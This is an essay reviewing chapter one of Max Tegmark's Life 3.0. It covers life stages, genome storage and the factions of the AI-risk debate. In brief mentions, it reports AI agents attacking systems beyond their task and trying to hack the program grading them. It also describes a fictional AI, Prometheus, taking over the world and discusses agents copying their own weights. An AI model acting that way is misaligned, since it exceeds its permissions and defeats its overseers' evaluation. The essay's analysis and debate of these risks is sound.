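# Chapter One of Max Tegmark's Life 3.0: The Stages of Life, the Camps in the AI Debate, and the Myths about AI

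## The three stages of life

*Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is a popular-science book about what may happen to human life if people build machines more intelligent than themselves. Its author, Max Tegmark, is a physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded. Knopf published the book on August 29, 2017, according to Knopf Doubleday's *Media Center*.

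Tegmark (2017) opens with a prelude, a short story in which a secret team builds an AI called Prometheus and uses it to take over the world. Chapter one, "Welcome to the Most Important Conversation of Our Time", contains a brief history of complexity in the universe, a classification of life into three stages, sections on controversies and misconceptions about AI, and a short guide to the rest of the book.

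The history covers 13.8 billion years. Life appeared on Earth about 4 billion years ago and humans about 100,000 years ago. Its theme is that life has grown more complex. Tegmark's explanation, as summarised in Education Week's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), is that evolution favours organisms complex enough to predict and exploit regularities around them. Those organisms make the environment more complex for others, which favours further complexity. The three stages extend this history to organisms that can change themselves.

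### Life and intelligence, defined broadly

Tegmark defines life as "a process that can retain its complexity and replicate". The passage containing this definition also appeared in Scientific American as *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?* In his view, life replicates information. When a bacterium copies its DNA, it arranges other atoms in the same pattern and creates no new ones. Tegmark then defines a living thing more fully as a self-replicating, information-processing system whose information determines both how it behaves and how its body is built. The body is its hardware, and its software is the algorithms and knowledge it uses to process what it senses and decide what to do.

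Tegmark defines life broadly because a definition that required cells would rule out intelligent machines and perhaps extraterrestrials. He also defines intelligence broadly, as the ability to accomplish complex goals. In an Ask Biologist podcast interview at Arizona State University, also titled *Life 3.0*, he said the aim was to avoid "carbon chauvinism", the attitude that only things made of carbon or cells can be smart. Two other terms from his list matter for the rest of the chapter. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability to accomplish any cognitive task at least as well as humans, and superintelligence is general intelligence far beyond the human level.

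In *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, a review of the book for *Physics Today*, the physicist Brian Keating (2018) objected to Tegmark's definition of life. He argued that an electronic thermostat should qualify as alive because it processes information, while it is not obvious that a bacterium does. This seems to be a misreading. A thermostat does not make more thermostats, and Tegmark himself uses the copying of bacterial DNA to illustrate replication. A thermostat does resemble an "intelligent agent", the computer-science term Tegmark borrows for anything that senses its surroundings and acts on what it senses, but that is a much weaker condition than being alive. A computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine, is a harder case. It meets the short definition but fails the longer one, because its code contains no instructions for building a computer.

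### Bacteria, people and what might come next

The chapter's example of Life 1.0 is bacteria. Many bacteria have a sensor for sugar and flagella, which are propeller-shaped structures for swimming. A single rule may connect the two: if there is less sugar here than a couple of seconds ago, reverse the flagella to change direction. The bacterium's DNA specifies this rule, along with the sensor and the flagella, so the bacterium does not learn it. Both the hardware (the sensor and flagella) and the software (the rule) evolved over many generations, as random mutations that improved sugar-finding spread.

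Humans are Life 2.0. Evolution still produced the body, but a newborn cannot walk, read, calculate or tell jokes, and learns to do these things later. Tegmark, a native Swedish speaker, told Ask A Biologist that learning English was like installing a module. Parents and teachers choose most of what a small child learns, but the child gradually takes over and chooses between French and Spanish, tennis and chess, or law and pharmacy.

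One advantage of learning over evolution is speed. Bacteria repeatedly exposed to antibiotics may evolve resistance over many generations, though no single bacterium changes its behaviour. A girl who learns that she has a peanut allergy stops eating peanuts the same day. The advantage is even larger for whole populations, because speech and writing let knowledge outlive the person who had it. Tegmark notes that human DNA has not changed dramatically in 50,000 years, while the information in brains, books and computers has grown enormously.

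Life 3.0 would also redesign its hardware. Tegmark notes that people cannot grow ten times taller, acquire a brain a thousand times bigger, or live for a million years. A being that could rebuild its body in such ways would no longer have to wait for evolution. Tegmark reports that many researchers expect Life 3.0 to arrive within the coming century through AI.

Some cases fall in between. Mice might count as 1.1, because they learn a good deal but have no language, so most of what they learn is lost when they die. People with pacemakers, artificial knees or cochlear implants might count as 2.1. The remark about mice should not be extended to animals in general, since *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* (2022), which introduces a collection of research on the subject, treats animals as having culture too, in simpler forms than humans do. Keating wondered whether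 the decimals imply a continuum, and what could separate Life 3.1 from Life 3.1415. Probably nothing could, because the decimals are not based on a scale. Tegmark says only that the boundaries between the stages are slightly fuzzy.

### How much DNA can hold

Tegmark supports the distinction between Life 1.0 and Life 2.0 by comparing how much information human DNA and synapses can store. The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome holds 6.4 billion bits, or 0.8 gigabytes. Tegmark estimates that the synapses, the connections between neurons, can store about 100 terabytes. That is 125,000 times as much, which Tegmark rounds to a hundred thousand. Tegmark concludes that it is physically impossible for a baby to be born speaking perfect English and ready for college entrance exams, because DNA can't store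 that much information.

The synapse figure holds up reasonably well. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* starts from 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ synapses each, assumes one bit per synapse after allowing for redundancy, and arrives at 10¹⁵ bits, give or take a factor of ten. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, instead calculated how much information it would take to list every connection in the brain. Picking out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 10¹¹), so listing 10¹⁴ connections takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is nearly 600,000 times what the genome can carry. DNA therefore cannot contain a complete wiring diagram of a human brain, and any detail that depends on the exact pattern of connections has to come from somewhere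 else.

The English-speaking baby is a different case because a language contains far less information than the brain can store. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated how much an adult English speaker has learned about the language. They assumed 40,000 words and idioms, each with a meaning that takes about 300 bits to specify, which gives 12 million bits. The sounds of the words add 400,000 bits, their frequencies add 80,000, and grammar adds fewer than a thousand. The total is about 12.5 million bits, with a plausible range from 0.8 million to 41 million.

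| What is stored | Bits | Size relative to the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of English (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 1.25 × 10⁷ | 0.002 |
| Working content of human memory (Thomas Landauer's estimate) | about 10⁹ | 0.16 |
| Human genome, maximum | 6.4 × 10⁹ | 1 |
| Synapses (Tegmark) | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 125,000 |
| Full list of brain connections (Zador) | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 580,000 |

English would take up about a fifth of one percent of the genome. Even the psychologist Thomas Landauer's disputed estimate for everything a person can be shown to remember would fit. These figures assume an efficient code, and the genome would also have to specify the machinery that turns the code into working neurons, so they don't show that a baby could be born speaking English. But "physically impossible" is too strong if the only reason is lack of space. A likelier reason babies aren't born knowing a language is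 that languages change within centuries, far too fast for natural selection to write one into DNA, and differ even between neighboring valleys. Zador illustrates the general point with fruit-eating animals, which can evolve a tendency to look for trees but must each learn where the local groves are.

Much could still be innate, because a genome too small to store a wiring diagram can store rules for wiring, and a short rule can specify many connections. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt walks within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of quite different length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Zador calls the genome's limited capacity a "genomic bottleneck" and suspects that it helps, because only general and reusable patterns get through. A follow-up, *Encoding innate ability through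 a genomic bottleneck* (2024), modelled it as lossy compression, in which a small genome keeps the most useful structure of a circuit and drops the rest. In people, inherited circuits for faces and possibly for language may provide a scaffold for learning. Tegmark's account of software installed after birth leaves most of this out.

### Whether people design their culture

Tegmark describes the software of Life 2.0 as "largely designed". The storage argument shows that a lot of information must reach the brain after birth, but not that anyone designed that information. For example, someone who decides to learn French is choosing a language that nobody designed.

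Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, gives the best-known example of useful knowledge that nobody designed, in a chapter included in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains compounds that release cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the rest for two days before baking it. The work takes women about a quarter of their day. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent acute sickness, so a mother who experimented sensibly would drop the other steps, and her family would develop chronic cyanide poisoning years later. Most people who follow the full procedure do not know why it works. Henrich argues that people copy successful and healthy neighbours, and that good procedures accumulate over generations without anyone having worked them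 out.

Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, extend the argument to modern inventions, which they describe as recombinations of ideas already in circulation. As evidence, they cite how often several people have independently invented the same thing, such as calculus or the telephone. They use Tegmark's metaphor, writing that cultural evolution "rewrote our brains' software", though in their version a process of copying and selection writes the software. *Not by transmission alone* (2021), by contrast, argues that researchers have concentrated on how ideas spread and neglected invention, which produces the variety that selection works on. The contribution of invention probably varies widely, with manioc processing and a vaccine at opposite ends of the range.

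This somewhat weakens the classification. In *Will AI Create a New Form of Life?*, Richer (2021), an Oxford psychologist, reviews the book from the standpoint of animal behaviour. He objects that Tegmark's scheme first treats humans as objects of natural selection, then as agents with goals at stage 2.0, without explaining the change, which he calls a sleight of hand. If "design" requires foresight, much of human culture doesn't qualify, and Life 2.0 would be better described as life that learns and passes on what it learns. If "design" includes trial, error and copying, humans easily qualify, but many machines might too.

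### The hardware condition

Leonardo Impett, writing in New Left Review, objects to Tegmark's vocabulary. The idea of life as information processing goes back to the cybernetics of the late 1940s, which grew out of American wartime work on radar and weapons control. Impett argues that the complete separation of hardware from software is a feature of today's computers, and that Tegmark projects it back onto living things, even naming the stages of life like software releases.

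Tegmark's distinction between hardware and software fits brains less well than computers. Deleting a program from a laptop leaves the chip unchanged, but learning physically alters synapses, which Tegmark's own calculation counts as where the software is stored. The same tissue is therefore both hardware and software. The three stages can still be defined without computing terms, and his examples would stay in the same stages. The first stage covers organisms that inherit nearly everything, the second those that acquire much of their behaviour during life, and the third those that could also rebuild their bodies on purpose.

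The economist Robin Hanson's criticism matters more for the rest of the book. Tegmark says the book is about the arrival of life that designs its hardware. "Actually, its not," Hanson replied in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He argued that the book contains little about redesigning hardware and that its core is a scenario in which AI systems quickly rewrite their own software. The prelude supports Hanson's point about emphasis. Prometheus finishes its first redesign of itself within an hour of launch and reaches version 10 by nightfall, changing only its software. Hardware improves later, when human engineers build what Prometheus describes in its research reports on new physical effects and manufacturing techniques. Within two years the team has better computers than anyone else, which it uses only to upgrade Prometheus.

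Prometheus has already surpassed its makers by the time it redesigns its own hardware. On a strict reading of the definitions, an AI that could rewrite only its software would be doing what Life 2.0 does, yet it could still be superintelligent. The boundary of Life 3.0 is therefore a poor guide to when AI becomes powerful or dangerous, the subject of the chapter's other parts.

### Does an AI system of late 2026 qualify?

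A leading language model working as an agent, able to write code and run commands, does not count as Life 3.0, though it comes much closer to meeting some of the conditions than others.

**Replication.** A trained model is a large file of numbers, and an agent with the right access can copy the file to another machine and start it there. Because the copy is exact, the model retains its complexity and so meets Tegmark's short definition of life, as a computer worm does. The longer definition is harder to meet, because the file does not determine the design of the chips it runs on, whereas bacterial DNA specifies the bacterium. Richer complains that Tegmark never properly says what the replicator, the equivalent of a gene, would be in Life 3.0. The file is the obvious candidate, but a new generation of models is usually not a copy of the old one. Developers train it afresh and carry over mostly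 code, data and know-how, which looks more like culture than heredity.

AI partly meets the condition of **redesigning its software**. It does a growing share of AI research, including writing the code that trains later models. But a model in use does not normally change its own numerical parameters, and people decide which training runs to start and which results to release. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters until performance improves, so no person or machine writes them one by one. Zador suggests that one might as well call such training "supervised evolution". Whether it counts as design is ambiguous in the same way as it is for human culture. Tegmark's standard for humans is lenient, since a child whose parents and teachers pick the lessons already qualifies as Life 2.0.

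**Designing its chips.** AI tools help engineers lay out chips, including some that AI runs on, but the engineers direct the design process, set the specifications and decide what goes into production. Prometheus also leaves the building to people, but it clearly designs its hardware, since it works out the new physics and the production methods itself.

Tegmark's three-line summary of the stages does not mention independence from people, but he also describes Life 3.0 as "the master of its own destiny". Needing outside help is not disqualifying in itself, since people need crops and a virus needs a cell. AI is more dependent than either, because people run the chip factories, the power supply and the data centres, and can decline to build the next one. Richer doubts that the energy problem would ever go away and expects a superintelligent silicon system to consume too much energy to be sustainable,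 but that is a guess about future energy use. For now, the more basic obstacle is that an AI system controls no supply of chips or electricity.

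## Digital utopians, techno-skeptics and the beneficial-AI movement

As long as AI depends on people in this way, people can decide how far to take it, but experts disagree about what they should do. In figure 1.2, Tegmark maps the experts' views by when, if ever, they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive and whether they think it will be good for humanity. He identifies three camps, each of which includes world-leading experts. The map also includes Luddites, but Tegmark does not count them as a camp or name any members.

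| Position | When will AGI come? | Will it be good? | What to do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital utopians | Mostly within 20 to 100 years | Almost certainly | Let digital minds develop freely |
| Techno-skeptics | Not for hundreds of years | Too early to ask | Get on with today's AI |
| Beneficial-AI movement | Possibly this century | Only if people prepare | Safety research |
| Luddites | No date given | No | Oppose AI |

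Utopians and skeptics agree that nobody should worry about AGI, but for different reasons. Worrying makes sense only if AGI has a fair chance of arriving and then a fair chance of going badly. Someone who puts those chances at 50% and 10% puts the risk of disaster at 5%. Skeptics think the first chance is close to zero, and utopians think the second is. Tegmark adds in a caption that concern also has to be useful, which it is because research and discussion now improve the odds of a good outcome. The beneficial-AI movement later split over what kind of action would improve those odds.

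The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. Tegmark recalls that before 2015 many AI researchers dismissed talk of AI risk as Luddite scaremongering. In *When Machines Run Amok*, a review of the book, Rose notes that critics had attacked people who warned of runaway superintelligence in the same terms. Tegmark makes Luddites a separate camp on his map of the debate, which lets him distance the beneficial-AI movement from the insult.

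### Digital utopians

Tegmark's main example of a utopian is Google co-founder Larry Page. On July 18, 2015, at a party that Elon Musk and his then wife gave in Napa Valley, Page and Musk argued about AI into the early morning as a circle of bystanders grew around them. In Tegmark's summary, Page held that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome is almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free. He also argued that life could spread through the galaxy only in digital form. His main fears were that paranoia about AI would delay this future, or that the military would take AI over. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page called Musk "specieist", accusing him of treating some life forms as inferior because they were made of silicon.

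Accounts of the date differ. Walter Isaacson's *The control key* (TIME, 2023) places a passionate debate between Musk and Page at Musk's 2013 birthday party, also in Napa. Tegmark was a guest in 2015, so his date is probably right for the argument he describes. Isaacson says Musk raised the subject with Page almost obsessively, so they may have had the argument more than once. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, puts the sentence about cosmic evolution in quotation marks as Page's view, but the words are Tegmark's paraphrase of a late-night conversation.

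Tegmark traces digital utopianism to the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Thelot (2026) writes in *The AI Apocalypse* that both dream of technology extending life and freeing the mind from the body. Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would eventually seek their own fortunes while humans, their aged parents, "silently fade away". Kurzweil instead expects people to merge with AI and share its powers.

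Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), defended the utopian view at a conference Tegmark helped organise in 2015. He still holds much of it. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that AI or AI-enhanced humans will inevitably succeed people as they are now. He gave four reasons: no single government can decide otherwise for humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. These reasons support a forecast but don't show whether the result is good. On that question, Sutton said people could choose to see AIs as offspring and take pride in them.

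The blogger Scott Alexander tested the charge of specieism in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He can imagine successors he would accept: conscious individuals with their own hopes, who make art and remember humans fondly. He then imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably just as conscious, yet Alexander bets that even Page would side with the humans. Nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. Alexander objects to killing and theft regardless of who commits them, and he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not use force.

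That answers the accusation of prejudice well. It also turns much of Page's position into an argument for the beneficial-AI movement, because Alexander doesn't expect acceptable successors to appear by default. A person can value digital life as highly as Page does and still think that getting the right kind takes work.

Torres rejects the whole aim, calling it pro-extinctionism, and accuses its supporters of a verbal trick. "Terminal extinction" means the human species dies out, while "final extinction" means it dies out and leaves no successors. Someone who cares only about preventing final extinction can claim to oppose human extinction while welcoming the end of the species. The distinction is useful and fits Moravec well, but Torres applies the pro-extinctionist label too widely. They apply it to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky because he said he would accept humanity's sacrifice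 if it were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that care about each other and enjoy life. Yudkowsky is also among the best-known opponents of building superintelligence, because he doesn't expect it to turn out anything like that.

In late 2022 a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, took up the utopian cause online. Its anonymous founder wrote of following the "will of the universe" toward greater civilisations. Justen reports in *A guide to the AI tribes* that fewer people have used the name since its peak in 2024, and that the movement's opposition to regulation has been absorbed by a group he calls the Tech Right, which includes the investor Marc Andreessen and President Trump's adviser David Sacks. Their best argument is that with every year of delay, people die of diseases that AI could have cured, and this argument doesn't depend on any belief about cosmic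 evolution. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes it seriously even though he wants to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

### Techno-skeptics

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". He also told Tegmark that worrying about AI risk could be a harmful distraction that slowed progress. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who helped create the Roomba vacuum cleaner, said in December 2014 that he was 100% sure human-level AGI would not come in Tegmark's lifetime, and he kept to that figure when Tegmark asked by email whether he meant 99%.

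Ng's remark is more reasonable than it sounds, because overpopulation on Mars could one day be a real problem, but nobody can do much about it before anyone has landed. The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an older page on the institute's website, warns readers not to judge Ng by this quotation alone. He does care about AI safety, but he prioritizes short-term problems because he expects AGI later than others do.

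Amodei makes a similar argument about 2023. He thinks calls for a pause made little sense then, because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive in significant ways. Studying them to make later systems safe was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he considered current models an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong. If he is right, the skeptics' point about timing was reasonable in 2023 but no longer holds.

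Brooks's certainty has aged worse than Ng's comparison. In January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he reviews every New Year's Day. He gave 2048 as the date for a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog, and did not expect to live to see one that understands people as well as a six-year-old does. He may still be right about both. But in November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, says the proof threw the field into disarray. It is now hard to defend giving a probability of exactly zero to everything AI has not yet done.

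The most influential skeptical position now depends less on dates. In "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve fast. Justen reports that the essay became a standard view against which others define their own, though no movement with conferences and lobbyists backs it. The position does not clearly fit any of Tegmark's camps, because Narayanan and Kapoor can accept rapid progress in what AI systems can do and still doubt that it will quickly give those systems power over the world.

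### How the beneficial-AI movement began

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, made the movement's case to Tegmark in a Paris café in June 2014. Progress in AI had persuaded him that human-level AGI was a real possibility this century. He was hopeful, but he thought that a good outcome wasn't guaranteed and that the questions researchers had to answer first were so hard that they should start right away.

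Tegmark had founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that spring with his wife Meia, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Harvard graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. About thirty people came to its first meeting, at Tegmark's house, and agreed that its first big goal should be to make AI-safety research mainstream. Tegmark, Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek wrote an opinion piece. The New York Times and many other newspapers rejected it, so the four posted it on Tegmark's Huffington Post blog. Arianna Huffington put it at the top of the front page, and a wave of media coverage followed.

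FLI then invited leading AI researchers to a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The organisers were outsiders to the field and their subject was controversial, so they chose a beach resort, used Tallinn's money to make attendance free, banned the media and picked the blandest title they could, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Russell helped bring in other AI leaders, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. The participants agreed on an open letter, which more than eight thousand people eventually signed. Its main point, in Tegmark's summary, was that AI research should aim at beneficial rather than undirected intelligence. The letter came with a detailed list of research topics.

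Impett, in *Prometheus Wired*, argues that the movement did not grow organically among concerned engineers in machine-learning laboratories, and points to its physicists and wealthy industrialists. Tegmark's account largely confirms this. He says that a handful of independent thinkers had done most of the work in the preceding decade, and that researchers who shared their concern often kept quiet for fear of looking alarmist. The movement's origins are a reason to ask whose priorities shaped it, but they are little evidence of whether AI is dangerous. Many engineers have since joined. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI progress could outrun human control. Two of them, Shane Legg and Ilya Sutskever, had been in Puerto Rico.

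### The split over slowing down

People with very different plans could easily sign a letter calling for beneficial AI. The older FLI page describes a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. At the time, FLI thought the best way to win was to speed up the wisdom by supporting safety research, not to impede the technology.

The institute has since changed its mind. In March 2023 it called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems, in a letter that over 30,000 people signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Our Position on AI* (2024) goes further and supports a moratorium on superintelligence that would last at least 15 years and continue until developers can offer safety guarantees that match the risks and the public has had a real say. The institute now considers superintelligence likely to be "unpredictable, uncontrollable,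 unalignable and ungovernable by existing institutions".

The race metaphor still fits quite well after this change. The older page assumed that AGI was probably decades away and that the safety research might take decades too. If AGI arrives early, the research may not finish in time however much money it gets, so the other way to win the race is to slow the technology.

In his October 2025 post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark divided the community into Camp A, which wants to "race to superintelligence safely", and Camp B, which does not want to race. People in Camp A typically say that superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism or China for example, so their own company or country had better build it first. People in Camp B expect a race to end in loss of control, tyranny or extinction. Tegmark associates Camp A with voluntary commitments by companies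 and Camp B with binding safety standards like those for medicines.

The post followed a public statement, organised by FLI, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Leaders of the main AI companies had signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Tegmark says he offered the new statement to the heads of all the leading US developers and none signed, which he takes as a sign that the statement separates the two groups. The lack of signatures is weaker evidence of this than he suggests. Some people who replied to him wanted international coordination but also safety work in case coordination fails, and did not think a relatively responsible developer should stop alone. Others objected that there is no agreed definition of superintelligence, so a ban could have bad effects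 or drive development into secrecy. Tegmark answered that experts and legislators usually work out the exact wording of a law once there is political will.

Another reply, *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, came from an alignment pessimist, someone who doubts that researchers will learn to give AI suitable goals in time. The writer supports stopping the race but finds Tegmark's framing counterproductive. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international agreement, and Plan 2 is to make superintelligence go well even if the race continues. A person can work on either and want both to succeed. The writer fears that asking people to pick a side will push those sincerely working on Plan 2 closer to those who mainly want the status of building superintelligence first. One commenter pointed out that anyone who doesn't expect the race to stop has a reason to want their own side to go faster, which limits how far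 the two groups can support each other.

Some evidence supports the fear of polarisation. A person who shared the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their time and money, concluded that most of the movement belonged to Camp A, on "the wrong side of history", and said they hardly thought of themselves as a member any more. But Tegmark did not start the quarrel. Justen describes long-running hostility over Anthropic. Some in the safety community regard the company as a hypocrite for building what it warns about, while others see it as the cautious developer that might set a standard for the rest.

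### Pacing

The events of 2026 make Tegmark's line harder to draw. *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. It leaves open when to use them.

In September Amodei went further and wrote that "we must slow the pace", because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading their work. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, then trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk, who by then owned a rival AI company, quickly said they agreed, according to The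 Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. On the same day, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could rise over time, with safeguards required before each increase.

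Amodei still seems to belong to Camp A in his goals. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He says Anthropic's "Race to the Top" means setting an example that competitors feel pressure to follow, and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he has moved toward Camp B in his methods, since he wants legal requirements and limits on speed. Tegmark's two tests, whether someone accepts the race and whether they want binding rules, no longer give the same answer.

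People still disagree about what to do while nobody knows whether superintelligence can be made safe. FLI would forbid its development until someone shows that it can be. Amodei and Altman would continue, with checks along the way, and Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Amodei would continue partly because he believes careful developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The criticism is fair, and it matters because a slower race still ends badly if Amodei is wrong.

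### Has Tegmark become a Luddite?

Tegmark defined Luddites as people who are convinced of a bad outcome and oppose AI. His institute now says superintelligence is likely to be uncontrollable and wants governments to forbid it for at least 15 years. In the book's 2017 classification, that is a clear move toward the Luddites, a group in which he did not include himself. It is also a move away from one of the book's hopes. Tegmark wrote that only Life 3.0 could spread life through a mostly lifeless cosmos and let the universe "wake up fully".

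Tegmark opposes one kind of AI but wants much more of another. In his 2025 post he looks forward to powerful but controllable tools that do science, cure diseases and raise productivity. FLI says that most of what people want from AI, including medical advances and individual tutoring, does not require superintelligence. The moratorium would also end if developers met its conditions, which a machine-breaker would not have written, so the label doesn't fit him.

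It is less clear whether his position is workable, because regulators would have to tell a controllable tool from a step toward superintelligence. The same general-purpose models now prove theorems, write software and help build their successors. Tegmark compares the rule he wants to the approval of medicines, in which independent experts judge each product before its release. Those experts can use trials to measure whether a drug is safe, but there is no equivalent test for superintelligence yet.

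## When superhuman AI will arrive, and who worries about it

How soon regulators will need such a test depends on when superintelligence could arrive. Tegmark addresses that question first in figure 1.5, which lists common myths about AI with his replies.

| Myth | Tegmark's reply |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence is certain to arrive by 2100 | It may take decades or centuries, or never happen; experts disagree, so nobody knows |
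| Superintelligence cannot arrive by 2100 | The same |
| Only Luddites worry about AI | Many leading AI researchers are concerned |
| The danger is that AI turns evil | The danger is a competent AI whose goals conflict with ours |
| The danger is that AI becomes conscious | The same |
| Robots are the main concern | A misaligned intelligence needs only an internet connection, not a body |
| AI cannot control humans | Intelligence enables control, which is how people control tigers |
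| Machines cannot have goals | A heat-seeking missile has one |
| People worry because superintelligence is only years away | It is at least decades away, but making it safe may take that long |

The reasoning behind the replies also appears online, in the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*.

### Neither certain nor impossible

Tegmark argues against certainty by citing forecasts that failed. His main example is the proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956, where ten people would spend two months trying to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. The proposal predicted a "significant advance" on at least one such problem, which was optimistic but far from a promise of human-level AI. *Timeline of AI timelines* lists better examples. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would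 be able to do any work a man can do, and the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

Other experts have been too pessimistic. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Britain's Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956, and a probe flew past Venus six years later. These cases show that confident experts can be wrong in either direction, but not how often, because Tegmark chose predictions that had failed.

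Some people even believe that superhuman AI is physically impossible. Tegmark answers that a brain is a collection of quarks and electrons arranged to act as a powerful computer, and that no law of physics forbids a more intelligent arrangement. This argument nearly proves that human-level AI is possible, since human brains exist. The argument for superhuman AI also relies on there being no known limit at the human level. Such a limit would be odd, because brains evolved to fit through a birth canal and run on food, constraints that don't apply to a data centre.

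But the physical possibility of superhuman AI doesn't determine when it will arrive. A crewed trip to another star breaks no law of physics either. Tegmark's arguments rule out a 0% or 100% probability that superhuman AI arrives this century, but they are compatible with a probability of 2% or 98%.

### What researchers forecast

AI researchers at the 2015 Puerto Rico conference answered a poll on when human-level AI would become at least 50% likely. The median answer was 2055 according to the book and 2045 according to the Future of Life Institute, whose page doesn't explain the difference. The cause could be a copying error or a different way of counting people who answered "never". Neither figure deserves much weight, because the guests at an invitation-only conference on the future of AI were not a random sample, and some of them guessed hundreds of years or more.

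For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed a much larger group, made up of researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast in 2023 gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. It then moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the period in which ChatGPT came out.

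The wording of the questions affected the answers even more than ChatGPT did. Some respondents had to name the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and their answers came to 17 years away. Others had to give the chance for fixed years, and their answers came to 34 years away. Another group estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, which is nearly the same as doing every task, and their combined answer was 2116. Many respondents probably had no settled view, since changing one word would not move a settled view by 70 years.

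Respondents expected narrower achievements much sooner. Grace and colleagues asked about 39 tasks, from folding laundry to building a payment-processing website, and in the combined forecasts, all but six had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

Some newer forecasts are no earlier than older ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals at almost all the non-physical tasks in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of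 predicting events, gave the same 80% and a median of 2047.

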